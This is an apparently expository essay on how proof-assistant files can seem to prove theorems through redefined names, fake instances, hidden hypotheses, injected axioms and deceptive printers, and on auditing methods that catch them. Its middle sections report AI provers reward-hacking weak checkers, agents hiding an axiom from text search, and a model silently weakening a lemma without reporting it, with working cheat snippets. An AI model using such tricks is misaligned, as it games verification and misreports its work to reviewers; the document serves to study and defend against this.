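  (equal 15 2025)
  :rule-classes nil
  :hints (("Goal" :use year-is-2025)))
```

The first theorem was true when ACL2 proved it. After the redefinition, the same formula states that 15 equals 2025, and ACL2 still treats it as proved.

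ACL2 users share their work in books, which are files of definitions and theorems that ACL2 certifies with the command `certify-book`. The command will not run if the session contains any change made while redefinition was switched on. Users can also list all redefined names. These safeguards suit a feature meant for prototyping, but they don't help a reader who accepts a session transcript in place of a certified book.

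Resubmitting a definition does not always update it. In an example from *Redundant Events*, in an older edition of the ACL2 manual, a function `foo` uses a macro `mac` that returns its argument. The user redefines `mac` to take the first element of a pair, then enters the definition of `foo` again. Because the text of `foo` has not changed, ACL2 considers the new definition redundant and ignores it. In the session, `foo` appears to use the new `mac`, but it still uses the old one.

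### Isabelle's overloaded constants

By design, some Isabelle constants can be defined after they are declared. In the versions discussed here, a user could declare a constant with a general type and no definition, then define it separately for different types. *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2019) gives the example of an operation that applies a permutation to all the atoms, or basic names, inside an object. The operation applies the permutation directly to a single atom, returns a number unchanged because numbers contain no atoms, and acts on each element of a list.

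An operation's definitions can't all be given at once, because users keep creating new types and want the operation to work on them too. Isabelle's type classes also rely on adding definitions later. Lean instead passes the chosen instance to the operation as an argument, which is why `instAddNat` appears in the full form of `2 + 2 = 4`. Coq does much the same. Kunčar and Popescu explain that Isabelle can't do this because types in its logic cannot depend on such arguments.

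Separate definitions are harmless as long as they don't overlap and don't form a circle. Steven Obua found that Isabelle2005 hardly checked for circles at all. It accepted a constant c with these two definitions, one for pairs and one for lists:

- c(xs, x) = c(x # xs), where x # xs is the list xs with x added at the front
- c(xs) = ¬ c(tail xs, head xs), where the head is the first element and the tail is the rest

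For a list with the single element x, the second definition gives c[x] = ¬ c([], x), and the first definition turns c([], x) into c[x]. Together they give c[x] = ¬ c[x], which is a contradiction.

Makarius Wenzel added a check based on work by Florian Haftmann, Obua and Christian Urban, and it has been part of Isabelle's kernel since Isabelle2007. It accepts fewer overloaded definitions, so that the system can always decide whether unfolding them ends. But it followed dependencies only from constant to constant. In 2014 Kunčar and Popescu discovered that a circle could pass through a type, and they published the problem in 2015. In slightly simplified notation, their example is:

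```isabelle
consts c :: 'a

typedef t = "{True, c}" by blast

defs c_def: "(c::bool) ≡ ¬ (∀(x::t) y. x = y)"
```

The first line declares c without defining it. The second creates a type t whose elements correspond to `True` and to the truth value of c. t has one element if c is true, because the two values are then the same, and two elements if c is false. The last line defines c to be true if and only if t does not have exactly one element.

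If c is true, then t has one element, so c is false by its own definition. If c is false, then t has two elements, so c is true. Isabelle derived `False` from this in a few lines. Kunčar and Popescu also found a separate error in the check for circular definitions that led to a contradiction without using types.

#### Why this False is real

`Demo.False` was an abbreviation for `True`, so unfolding it left a trivial but correct theorem. The `False` in these Isabelle proofs is the library's own. The argument that definitions are safe assumes that unfolding can remove every new name. Here the unfolding never ends, because `c` leads to `t` and `t` leads back to `c`, so the definitions behave like a false axiom.

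A proof of `False` also has different consequences for a reviewer, because a user can derive Fermat's Last Theorem from it with the standard numbers and the standard power. The constant c doesn't have to occur in the statement or in any definition it depends on, so a reviewer could read all of those and find nothing wrong. The statement would also match a trusted copy.

A bug in a kernel can have the same effect. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) describes how Ramana Kumar used a bug in Lean's kernel to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Paulson adds that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and links to a January 2026 account of them.

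#### The repair

Kunčar and Popescu solved this by following dependencies through types as well as constants. If a definition mentions a type, the new constant depends on that type and on everything the type depends on. Isabelle then finds the cycle from c to t and back, and rejects the last line of the example. They proved that if definitions don't overlap and every chain of these dependencies ends, the definitions cannot introduce a contradiction. They later proved that every definition can be removed from a proof, which restores the argument that failed for c.

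Kunčar first released the change as a patch for Isabelle2014. According to the patch's web page, also titled *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, the change did not noticeably slow down building the whole Isabelle distribution and its large archive of proofs. Isabelle2016 included a correction based on this work.

Kubota accepted that the repair might work but objected to the design, calling the approach "rather preliminary" because Isabelle tracks the dependencies in the background. Kubota would have preferred a formal language in which nobody can write the circular definition.

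Another response was that users should take responsibility for their definitions. A participant in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, a 2018 mailing-list discussion, tentatively attributed this view to Paulson, who wrote there that developers take soundness bugs very seriously. This is reasonable to ask of someone building a theory for their own use, who has no reason to define c circularly, but it does not help someone who receives another person's file. Tjark Weber made a related point in the Isabelle users' discussion with Makarius about the 2015 paper, where he observed that proof assistants had developed among people who "typically act in good faith".

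## How often AI provers use these devices

In February 2026, Lean users discussing cheating by AI systems could not cite a clear example. In *zero-trust AI benchmark*, Hatfield (2026) described a test of language models on 297 unsolved conjectures stated in Lean. Hatfield's program compiled each proof, treated warnings as errors, banned 19 words such as `sorry`, and checked the axiom report. Adomas Baliuka replied that these checks would miss some files that only appear to prove a theorem. Baliuka knew of no language model that had used such a trick to cheat on a benchmark, but expected it to happen eventually, especially if developers trained models on direct feedback from a proof assistant. Hatfield agreed that the checks did not cover redefinitions.

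A month later, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reported a case very close to the one Baliuka had predicted.

### Training against a proof checker

LongCat-Flash-Prover is a language model with 560 billion parameters that writes Lean proofs. Meituan's LongCat team trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Lean is useful for scoring because it checks proofs automatically and its kernel rejects invalid ones. But the model learns to produce whatever the scoring program accepts, whether or not the developers would call it a proof of the problem.

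The scoring program checked only that the file compiled with no missing proofs and that the target theorem matched the original. The model could edit everything else in the file, including the `import` and `open` lines, helper lemmas, definitions and instances. This freedom was reasonable because long proofs usually need helper lemmas, and the team also trained the model to split hard theorems into lemmas and prove them separately.

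Around the 80th training step, the pass rate on the training problems rose sharply. The team investigated and found that the model was cheating through the editable part of the file.

The rise was probably so fast partly because an axiom that asserts `False` "solves" every problem, whereas a new mathematical technique helps with only some. The team's training method is also a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. When every honest attempt at a problem fails and one cheat succeeds, training strongly reinforces the cheat.

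The team then wrote a stricter checker. It converts the problem file and the submitted file into syntax trees, which show each file's declarations and commands, and looks for differences that indicate cheating. They added this check to the reward and restarted training from step 80, and this time the pass rate did not surge.

### What the syntax-tree check rejected

To compare the two runs, the team had both models write proofs for 1,024 training problems and applied the checks one after another:

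| Checks applied | Original run, step 100 | Repaired run, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles, no missing proofs | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| Target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| Surrounding code also passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

In the original run, the theorem check removed only four proofs, as expected, since attempts that altered the theorem had earned no reward during training. The syntax-tree check removed 713 of the remaining 999 proofs, or 71%. Anyone relying on only the first two checks would have concluded that the model could solve nearly every problem.

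The original model also seems to have cheated at the expense of finding honest proofs. After 80 shared steps, the original run continued for 20 more and the repaired run for 16, yet the original model produced far fewer proofs that passed all three checks.

The repaired model still had 203 proofs that passed the theorem check but failed the last check. Some of these may reflect habits the model picked up before step 80. Others could be false alarms, because a syntax tree shows that a file declares an instance or a notation but not whether the declaration affects the theorem. For the same reason, the 713 rejected files may not all be fake proofs. I still expect most of them to be fake, given how suddenly the pass rate rose and how far it fell under the new reward.

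### Nine ways of cheating

The team analysed the cheating model's output and sorted what it found into nine patterns:

1. Replacing the theorem with a trivial one of the same name.
2. Writing `#exit` above the theorem. Lean stops there, but a program that searches the text still finds the theorem below.
3. Assuming something false with `axiom` or `opaque`.
4. Adding or changing syntax, for example with a macro or notation.
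5. Marking declarations `unsafe` or `partial` to avoid safety checks, such as the requirement that a recursion ends.
6. Adding a hypothesis with `variable`.
7. Redefining a name that the statement uses.
8. Declaring a local instance.
9. Changing a definition supplied with the problem, such as the number `year`.

The paper illustrates the patterns with the 2025 Putnam problem about divisors of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ. Its example of a redefined name doesn't work on the problem as stated. In condensed form, the relevant lines are these:

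```lean
def pow (_ _ : ℕ) : ℕ := 0

-- original statement:   d ∣ (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n)
-- example's statement:  d ∣ (pow 2025 n - pow 15 n)
```

With this `pow`, the difference is always 0, as it was with the altered `year`. But defining a function called `pow` doesn't change the meaning of `^`, which Lean interprets through an instance. The example succeeds only because its theorem uses `pow` in place of `^`. The theorem also has a new name ending in `_hijacked`. A check that compares the theorem with the original should reject it for either change. According to a comment in the code, the example assumes a problem originally stated with `pow`, and the text of such a problem could stay the same.

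The example of a local instance is much more convincing. Here it is with a name added:

```lean
local instance anyDivides : Dvd ℕ where
  dvd _ _ := True
```

Like `alwaysOne`, this instance takes precedence over the library's because it is more recent. The hypothesis `d ∣ (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n)` therefore elaborates to

```
@Dvd.dvd ℕ anyDivides d (2025 ^ n - 15 ^ n)
```

and is true for every `d`. As with the altered `year`, any nonempty S then contains every positive integer, and the proof is short. Nobody has changed a character of the statement. The file also compiles without an extra axiom, so it would pass both of the original checks.

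The paper's description of this pattern doesn't fit its own example. It describes supplying a fake instance for a type such as `False`, which would require a proof of `False` and therefore some further trick, whereas the divisibility instance requires neither.

### The unknown share of renaming

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* does not report how many proofs used each pattern. The 713 rejected proofs show that the model often exploited the surrounding code, but not how often it did so by changing a name or an instance. The printed examples don't help estimate that frequency, since they all concern one problem and some openly assume a different version of it.

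My guess is that changed names and instances were a minority. Reinforcement learning favours tricks that work on many problems, and `anyDivides` helps only with statements about divisibility. A false axiom works everywhere. So does a contradictory variable, although the team's server ran Lean 4.15, so the model would have needed an `include` command or an assumption in square brackets, such as this one:

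```lean
variable [Fact False]
```

`Fact` is a Mathlib class that lets instance search supply the proof of a proposition. The line adds the assumption `False` to every theorem below it, whatever the theorem is about. If this guess is right, a model would need a more specific trick mainly when the checker blocked the general ones. Counting how often each pattern appears could easily prove the guess wrong.

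### What AXLE's traffic shows

Xin and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They took a random sample of 1,000 requests that users had sent to AXLE's `verify_proof` tool. They ran the same requests through two stricter tools, Comparator and SafeVerify, which also recheck the proofs in the kernel. They found no request that wrongly passed AXLE's fast check and failed a stricter one. (SafeVerify did reject seven files that AXLE accepted, but only because of how Lean names private helper definitions.)

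The two results are compatible because the type comparison that caught `hack.sqrt` is part of AXLE's fast check. It should catch `anyDivides` too, since the instance is part of the type. If a user had submitted such a file, it would be among the 880 requests that both AXLE and Comparator rejected. Most of those may be failed or unfinished proofs, but Xin and colleagues give no breakdown, so the published figures don't show how many involved shadowing.

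The comparison measures only how often a file passes the fast check using a method that the stricter tools block. The paper's main example is a program that inserts an unchecked declaration directly into Lean's environment. Comparator also compares the definitions behind a statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom explain, so an altered definition that AXLE missed should also have caused a disagreement.

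Even for these tricks, the evidence is limited. Of the 1,000 requests, AXLE and Comparator both accepted only 58, and Comparator ran out of time on 62. None of the 58 accepted proofs was a bad case, but at the 95% confidence level, the true rate among accepted proofs could still be as high as about 5%.

The proofs also came from different situations. Xin and colleagues describe AXLE's users as cooperating clients, whereas the LongCat model had been rewarded over many training steps for whatever got past a weak checker. A model trained with AXLE's check as its reward would gain nothing from shadowing `sqrt`, so I'd expect it to do so rarely. It could still learn to exploit any gaps in that check.

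The defences against redefinition in *OEIS Open* and *FrontierMath Erdős* are weaker evidence than either study, since a designer can block an attack without having seen a model try it. But Adamczewski publishes the rejected *OEIS Open* submissions with the checker's output for each attempt, so someone could count the attempts at redefinition.

### Injected axioms and exploited bugs

In other incidents from 2026, AI provers got past weak checks without shadowing. Xin and colleagues report that two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, did this on FormalQualBench, a benchmark from the company Math Inc. One purported proof of the Banach–Stone theorem, a result about spaces of continuous functions, joined the strings "ax" and "iom" while Lean was processing the file. It then used the combined string to declare an axiom and derived the theorem from that axiom.

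The word `axiom` therefore never appears in the source, and an agent would probably write the declaration this way only to get around a text search. But the theorem's names and symbols can all keep their standard meanings, and the axiom report shows the assumption.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three of the benchmark solutions claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an earlier prover trained by reinforcement learning, to a bug involving Lean's `apply?` tactic. This tactic searches the library for a result that would prove the current goal. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a file could compile without the usual warning about a missing proof even when `apply?` had not found one.

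In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) checked the axioms behind every compiled proof from the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems. Some proofs depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean uses for a missing proof, even though they contained no visible `sorry`. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 solutions found by ordinary sampling and 11 found by tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19, respectively.

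These numbers are small relative to the benchmark's 659 problems, but not relative to the model's published score with 32 attempts, which is 1.4%, or about nine problems. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to tree search.

These cases support the general worry that a prover will exploit a weak checker, but they give little evidence of how often it will do so with a new definition or instance. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list improper axioms, unsafe tactics and the compiler-based tactic `native_decide` as ways a benchmark can accept a bad proof. They do not list shadowed names.

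### Honest accidents

An AI system can also change what a theorem states even when it gets no reward for cheating. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026), an experience report on a proof in Rocq, describes a language model that got stuck proving that a program which runs forever still does so after compilation. The model removed a bound on "fuel", the number of steps allowed in a simulated run, from the statement. It then supplied zero as the amount of fuel and did not report the difficulty. The change was discovered during the proof of the top-level theorem, which needed the stronger result.

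Calling this an accident is debatable, since the edit made the model's task easier. The model changed the statement itself, without changing what any name in it meant. A lemma used in a larger proof has some protection against such edits, because a weakened version may not be strong enough for that proof. The final theorem lacks this protection because no larger proof depends on it.

*FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that build large Lean libraries from the mathematical literature, and it treats inadvertent edits as a routine risk. Before an agent starts work, the system records a hash, a short fingerprint, of the statement of every existing top-level declaration. When the agent stops, the system recomputes the hashes, and if any has changed, it rejects the work and tells the agent to restore the original statement. It takes the hashes from Lean's internal declarations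 because a file's own code can change a statement in ways that a review of the source text might miss.

Name clashes also arise when a program combines several AI attempts at the same problem, since two attempts can give different helpers the same name. AXLE's `merge` tool renames one of the clashing declarations if their types differ. If the types match, it treats the declarations as duplicates and keeps one. This is safe for theorems, because any proof of the statement is enough. Definitions would need more care, since `year := 2025` and `year := 15` have the same type but different values.

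Much more often, a formal statement is simply wrong from the start. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they had a mechanical certificate of a real defect, such as a counterexample or a set of hypotheses that cannot all hold. (The versions overlap, so these figures don't give a rate per distinct problem.)

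One problem in the benchmark CombiBench had a contradictory hypothesis like those that a `variable` line can hide. N was supposed to be the smallest period of a word, so the statement required that no smaller number be a period. But the formal definition always counts 0 as a period, so no N could satisfy the hypotheses.

A simpler error affected Hatfield's benchmark, whose only verified solution, by Gemini 3 Flash, appeared to settle the open Green's Problem 24. Hatfield withdrew the claim after Paul Lezeau pointed out that the Lean theorem was only a trivial upper bound, which was already in the literature and had been mistakenly labelled as open in the problem collection.

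## Finding a substituted name by inspection

A reader who has only the submitted file can still find out what its names refer to. The checks most people run first don't help, because they test the proof but not the statement.

### Checks that a false False passes

The file with `Demo.False` compiles, and Lean's editor shows the blue double check mark beside `oops`. According to The Lean Language Reference, this mark gives the same guarantee as a build without errors or warnings. Either check catches an unfinished proof or an explicit `sorry` in the theorem itself.

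The axiom report also covers every lemma that the theorem uses. If an earlier lemma contains `sorry`, the theorem still gets its double check mark, but the report lists `sorryAx`. The report would also list a false axiom. For the false `False` it is empty:

```lean
#print axioms Demo.oops
-- 'Demo.oops' does not depend on any axioms
```

The axiom report lists only assumptions, so it omits `Demo.False`, which is a definition. For `fermat` with the instance `alwaysOne`, it lists at most Lean's standard axioms, which legitimate proofs also use.

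Replaying the proof is a stronger test of whether the kernel accepts it. The tool `lean4checker` reads the declarations that Lean saved when it built the project and sends them through the kernel again. This exposes code that added a theorem to the environment without a kernel check. But Lean had already resolved the short name `False` to `Demo.False` before it saved the declarations, so the kernel receives `Demo.False` again and accepts the proof. According to the manual, the check is meaningful only if the imported libraries do not "use Lean's extensibility to change the interpretation of the theorem statement".

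Rocq's checks have the same gap. `Print Assumptions oops` prints "Closed under the global context", which means the theorem rests on no axioms. Adams noted in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) that Rocq's separate checker, Coqchk, could print the names of the theorems it had checked but not their statements. Adams considers a successful replay of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know what the checker replayed.

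### Going to the definition

In Lean's editor, a reader can click on a name to jump to its definition. Clicking on the `False` in `oops` opens the line `def False : Prop := True`. A reader can also detect `Nat.False`, whose prefix suggests that it comes from the library, and a name with a Greek letter in place of a Latin one this way, because the editor opens both definitions in the submitted file.

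Commands give the same information as text:

```lean
#check Demo.oops     -- Demo.oops : Demo.False
#print Demo.False    -- def Demo.False : Prop := True
#print False         -- inductive False : Prop   (no constructors)
```

Lean prints the shortest name that refers to a constant at the point where the command runs, so inside `namespace Demo` the first of these commands shows the type as plain `False`. Running it after `end Demo`, or turning on the option `pp.fullNames`, shows the full name.

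Looking up each name in a theorem does not reveal a hypothesis added by a `variable` line, because no word in the theorem refers to it, but `#check` prints the hypothesis. Each lookup also shows only one level of definition, so if `year` is defined using `gap`, looking up `year` does not reveal a change to `gap`.

### Printing hidden arguments and tracing the search

`#check fermat` shows an ordinary statement, because Lean hides the instance behind `^`. The option `pp.explicit` reveals it:

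```lean
set_option pp.explicit true in
#check fermat
-- each power now has the form
--   @HPow.hPow Nat Nat Nat (@instHPow Nat Nat alwaysOne) a n
```

A careful writer would choose a less conspicuous name than `alwaysOne`. An instance declared as `instPowNat` inside `namespace hack` has the full name `hack.instPowNat`, but within that namespace Lean prints it as `instPowNat`, just like the standard instance. The option `pp.all` reveals the difference by printing full names, but it also prints hidden arguments and makes the output much longer.

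A reader who suspects one particular symbol can ask Lean which instance it would choose:

```lean
#synth Pow Nat Nat    -- alwaysOne
#print alwaysOne      -- shows a function that always returns 1
```

`#synth` finds the instance that is in effect at the line where it is run. If the writer declared a `local instance` and closed the section after the theorem, `#synth` at the end of the file finds the standard power instance. The reader has to put the command right next to the theorem, whereas `pp.explicit` works anywhere because it prints the stored statement.

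Tracing the search, as Lee suggested, also shows which candidates lost. With the line `set_option trace.Meta.synthInstance true in` above the theorem, the part of the output about `^` looks roughly like this:

```
HPow Nat Nat Nat
  apply @instHPow to HPow Nat Nat Nat
    new goal Pow Nat Nat
      instances: #[instPowNat, alwaysOne]
  apply alwaysOne to Pow Nat Nat
```

Lean tries the instances in the list from right to left. Two instances for exactly the same type are a reason to look further, even if the reader recognises neither name. The full trace is long because Lean also searches for instances for `+`, `<` and each numeral. It does not cover `Demo.False`, which involves no instance search.

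### Locate and About in Rocq

Rocq has commands made for this purpose. In a file `Demo.v` that begins with `Definition False := True`, they give this output, slightly shortened:

```coq
Locate False.
(* Constant Demo.False
   Inductive Corelib.Init.Logic.False
     (shorter name to refer to it in current context
      is Logic.False) *)

About False.
(* False : Prop
   Expands to: Constant Demo.False *)
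```

`Locate` lists every object that the short name could refer to, including both the new constant and the one it displaced. `About` describes only the current one. The option `Set Printing All`, whose name resembles Lean's `pp.all`, expands notations and shows implicit arguments but still prints `Demo.False` as `False`.

`Locate` also accepts symbols. Since `^` on Rocq's natural numbers is notation, a writer would change it by declaring new notation:

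```coq
Definition one (_ _ : nat) := 1.
Infix "^" := one : nat_scope.

Locate "^".    (* Notation "x ^ y" := (one x y) : nat_scope *)
```

In an unaltered file, the right-hand side would be `Nat.pow x y`. If a library defines its symbols through type classes, `Locate` finds only the general operation, and the reader needs `Set Printing All` to see the instance.

### Restating the theorem in a clean file

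Instead of reading Lean's output, a reader can write the expected statement in a new file and offer the submitted theorem as its proof:

```lean
-- Check.lean
import Mathlib
import Proof    -- the submitted file

example : False := Demo.oops
-- error: type mismatch
--   Demo.oops has type Demo.False
--   but is expected to have type False
```

The namespace `Demo` is not open in the new file, so `False` has its standard meaning. A hidden hypothesis also causes a mismatch, because `fermat` with the premise `2 = 3` proves an implication, not the theorem itself.

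For the power that always equals 1, a formula typed out here would itself pick up `alwaysOne`, so the reader has to use the separately compiled `Goal` from the discussion of import order. The check then fails as it should:

```lean
theorem checked : Goal := fermat
-- error: type mismatch
--   fermat has type
--     ∀ (a b c n : Nat), 0 < a → 0 < b → 2 < n →
--       a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
--   but is expected to have type Goal
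```

The message is confusing because the type it prints for `fermat` matches the text of `Goal` word for word. A reader who mistakes this for a quirk of Lean and moves an import to make the message go away would lose the evidence that a name was substituted.

The table compares these checks in Lean on four of the earlier examples, assuming that nobody has tampered with Lean's output.

| Check | `Demo.False` | Hypothesis `2 = 3` from a `variable` line | `alwaysOne` | `year` changed to 15 |
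|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation, check marks, axiom report, replay | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| `#check` outside the namespace | exposed | exposed | missed | missed |
| `#check` with `pp.all` | exposed | exposed | exposed | missed |
| Instance trace | missed | missed | exposed | missed |
| Statement compiled separately, using the file's own `year` | exposed | exposed | exposed | missed |
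| `pp.all`, then reading every definition | exposed | exposed | exposed | exposed, if the reader knows the right value |

Proving basic facts about a symbol is another way to find a bad instance, with the weaknesses described earlier.

### When the printer is part of the suspect file

The printed output above comes from a Lean session that has loaded the submitted code, and that code can change how Lean prints. *OPAL* (2026), which describes coding agents that shorten and speed up proofs across whole libraries, warns that custom notation can make different statements print identically. Its system therefore compares Lean's internal expressions instead of printed text.

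`pp.all` switches notation off, but a file can also register a delaborator, a program that Lean runs to turn an internal expression back into text:

```lean
open Lean PrettyPrinter Delaborator in
@[delab app.Demo.False]
def hide : Delab := return mkIdent `False
```

After this declaration, `#check Demo.oops` prints the type as `False` even outside the namespace and with `pp.all` on. The effect carries over to any file that imports this one. The reader can get around it by asking for the names of the constants as plain data:

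```lean
open Lean in
run_meta logInfo m!"{(← getConstInfo `Demo.oops).type.getUsedConstants}"
-- #[Demo.False]
```

This avoids the delaborator, but it still runs inside Lean with the submitted code loaded. A separate program is safer. The Lean manual mentions that some external checkers can print raw terms, which are unaffected by any changes the source file makes to the parser or notation. The output is hard to read, but a reader can search it to find out whether `Demo.False` or `alwaysOne` occurs in a statement.

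Other systems have had the same weakness. Adams points out that a HOL Light user can simply replace the printer with a bogus one. Even the genuine printer could mislead in the versions Adams examined. One of the examples displays this theorem:

```
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

In HOL Light's notation, this reads "there is a number x that every number y equals", which is false. The actual theorem is only that some x equals a variable whose name is the five characters `!y. y`. Lean would print such a name between special quotation marks.

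HOL Light's printer also left out types, so a theorem proved only for a type with one element could appear to hold for every type, much like the theorem about `Tiny.Nat`. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) addresses the same problem in Isabelle. It gives the example of a pair (c, d) whose parts must involve the same unknown type. If the pair is printed without types and read back, its parts can involve different ones. The paper aims for a set of type annotations that is complete, so no information is lost, and minimal, so the output stays readable.

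### Reading back what a system prints

Pollack saw in 1997 that printing deserved as much suspicion as proof checking. People read a string of characters, while the checker works on an internal tree. Readers who don't understand how the two correspond can't believe anything the checker reports, however reliable its kernel. Pollack accepted elaborate, user-defined syntax for writing proofs, but required the system to also support an official syntax that it can both parse and print, with simple rules that a reader can learn.

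Pollack also concluded that a reader needs to read only the unproved assumptions, the statement, and the definitions that the statement uses, directly or through other definitions. The trusted checker should print these. The reader can skip the proof, along with the lemmas and any definitions that only the proof uses, because the checker has verified them. A reader who follows this rule will see `Demo.False := True`, the body of `alwaysOne`, and the altered `year`.

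Wiedijk turned the concern about printing into a test that a program can run. According to a 2017 mailing-list message by Kubota, a system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly parse the formulas it printed itself. The HOL Light theorem above fails this test because the system parses its printed form as a claim about every y.

Wiedijk's *Stateless HOL* (2011) describes a modified version of HOL Light in which a user can withdraw the definition of a constant X and define X again. The kernel treats the two as different constants and does not combine theorems about them, so the logic stays consistent. But a theorem about the old X still prints as a theorem about X, and reading that text back in gives a statement about the new one. Wiedijk suggests that the printer could compare each constant with the constant that currently has its name and print something like "obsolete theorem" if they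 differ.

Wiedijk's test doesn't catch `Demo.False`, because Lean reads back the name it prints as `Demo.False` both inside the namespace, where it prints `False`, and outside, where it prints `Demo.False`. The test does catch a `local instance` after its section has ended, since Lean still prints `a ^ n` but now reads `^` as the standard power. Reading the text back in a clean file would catch both, because it compares what the text means in the original file with its standard meaning.

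In a reply reproduced in Kubota's message, Adams gives the example of a system that passes Wiedijk's test even though it prints "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", because it swaps them back when it reads. Printing a formula and reading it back leaves it unchanged, but a human reader sees the opposite of what the system proved. Adams therefore also asks for faithfulness, meaning the printed text must correctly represent the internal formula.

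The `hide` example shows how Wiedijk's test differs from a faithfulness requirement. Outside the namespace, the example fails the test because the printed `False` reads back as the library's `False`. If the writer also declares `notation "False" => Demo.False`, the printed name reads back correctly and the file passes, so only the faithfulness requirement rules it out.

Kubota built Adams's scenario in R0, a small proof checker that Kubota wrote. The script defines a constant as T, R0's name for truth, and prints it. It then withdraws the names T and F and gives the name F to the object that was named T. When R0 prints the constant again, the output is F. With the standard definitions loaded, R0 withdraws a name only if the user started it with a special flag.

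Neither property helps detect an altered definition, because `year` prints faithfully as `year` and reads back as the same constant whether its value is 2025 or 15.

### The Flyspeck audit

Adams combined these ideas into a procedure called proof auditing and tried it on Flyspeck, the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales led the project, which took about 20 person-years and finished in 2014.

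An auditor first replays the project and exports its proof steps to a separate, more trustworthy system, then examines the display settings, the list of axioms, the final theorem, and every definition it depends on there. The auditor doesn't need to read the original scripts, which Adams avoided because a trick in them can be hard to find. As a demonstration, Adams made a trigonometric lemma false by changing an exponent from 2 to 4 and still got HOL Light to accept it, using a project function called `eval` that could bypass HOL Light's protections. A reviewer searching the scripts for `eval` would find more than 30 other, unrelated uses of the name. The altered script failed in the version of HOL Light that exports proofs.

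The audit covered the main mathematical text of Flyspeck, about 450,000 lines. Exporting it took around seven hours. Importing it took six hours in HOL Zero, which Adams designed for trustworthy display, and half an hour in a second copy of HOL Light. The axioms and the printed theorem were as Adams expected. The theorem was that three technical assumptions, which other parts of the project establish, imply `the_kepler_conjecture`.

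That name is itself a defined constant, so the printed theorem says nothing about spheres until the reader looks it up. The definition says that for every packing V there is a constant c such that, for every radius r ≥ 1,

|V ∩ B(r)| ≤ πr³/√18 + c·r²

where V is the set of centres of spheres of radius 1, and B(r) is a ball of radius r around the origin. A small sphere has volume 4π/3 and the ball has volume 4πr³/3. Dividing the inequality by r³ therefore turns the left side into the share of the ball that the spheres fill, apart from those that cross its edge. The right side becomes π/√18 + c/r. As r grows, c/r vanishes and leaves π/√18, or about 74%.

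Adams then looked up `packing`, which requires any two distinct centres to be at least 2 apart. This is correct for spheres of radius 1. A larger number would have made the theorem nearly trivial without changing its printed form. If the definition required a distance of 3, spheres of radius 1.5 around the same centres could not overlap, so the original spheres would fill at most (2/3)³ of space, or about 30%. The bound of 74% could then be proved in a few lines by comparing volumes.

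The audit stops after these two definitions. Adams names five more that a full review would have to cover (`vec`, `ball`, `dist`, `CARD` and `real_of_num`) but gives no total. Adams also left out the three assumptions, which expand into enormous expressions. The audit was not independent, because Adams had worked on Flyspeck. The audit shows that the procedure can handle a project of this size, but not that every definition in Flyspeck is right.

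### How much a reader has to follow

Even Lee's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, in the version with no substituted names, contains twelve constants when Lean prints it in full, including the instances behind `+`, `^`, `<` and the numerals. All twelve come from Lean's own library, so a reader who trusts the library only has to confirm their full names.

For a theorem with definitions of its own, *OPAL* specifies a search that starts from the constants in the theorem's type, follows the bodies of definitions and instances and the constructors of new types, and never enters a proof. A program can carry out this version of Pollack's rule and list the definitions, but for a new theorem someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether each one is right. For the classification of finite simple groups, that means checking thousands of lines.

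In November 2025, Chow (2025) asked in *Flyspecking Flyspeck*, a Lean users' discussion named after an earlier paper by Adams (2014), whether Lean supports the kind of audit that Adams had proposed. Henrik Böving answered that the tool `lean4export` writes out Lean's proofs for checkers that other people have written. Chow wondered how independent such a check is if, for instance, Lean and the checker use the same library for large-number arithmetic.

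Chow also raised a problem that Adams's procedure doesn't solve. If Mathlib changes a definition after someone has carefully checked every Mathlib definition behind a theorem, the theorem might still compile but no longer mean quite the same thing. Floris van Doorn agreed that this "definition drift" can happen. Mathlib's reviewers usually prevent changes in mathematical meaning, but edge cases could get through. Each Lean project records the exact version of Mathlib it uses, so the meaning stays fixed until someone updates the project to a different version.

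Updates are routine, though, and other participants said that they very often break proofs. The person repairing the proofs then has to edit many files at once, and a definition that changed without breaking anything causes no error. A review of the definitions therefore applies only to one version of the project and of Mathlib, and the reviewer has to check after each update which definitions have changed.

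## Checking a proof against a trusted copy of the statement

Someone who already has the correct formal statement doesn't need to work out what each name in a submitted file refers to. They can write and compile a trusted copy of the theorem, then use a program to compare the submitted theorem with it and reject the submission if the two differ. The trusted copy contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, along with any definitions the theorem needs that aren't in the standard libraries.

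### The comparison as an algorithm

Lean's checking tools differ in their details, but a full check has six steps:

1. Compile the trusted copy without loading any of the submitter's code.
2. Compile the submission in isolation, so that code it runs can't alter the trusted copy, the library or the checking program.
3. Find the theorem by its full name in both results and compare the two statements as kernel expressions. They must have the same constants in the same places.
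4. Compare the definition of every constant in the statement, then of every constant in those definitions, and so on until no new ones appear.
5. List the axioms behind the submitted proof and reject any that the checking party has not permitted.
6. Send the submission through the kernel again, without relying on any check made during compilation.

Steps 3 and 4 establish that the submitted theorem has the intended statement. Steps 5 and 6 establish that it has a valid proof.

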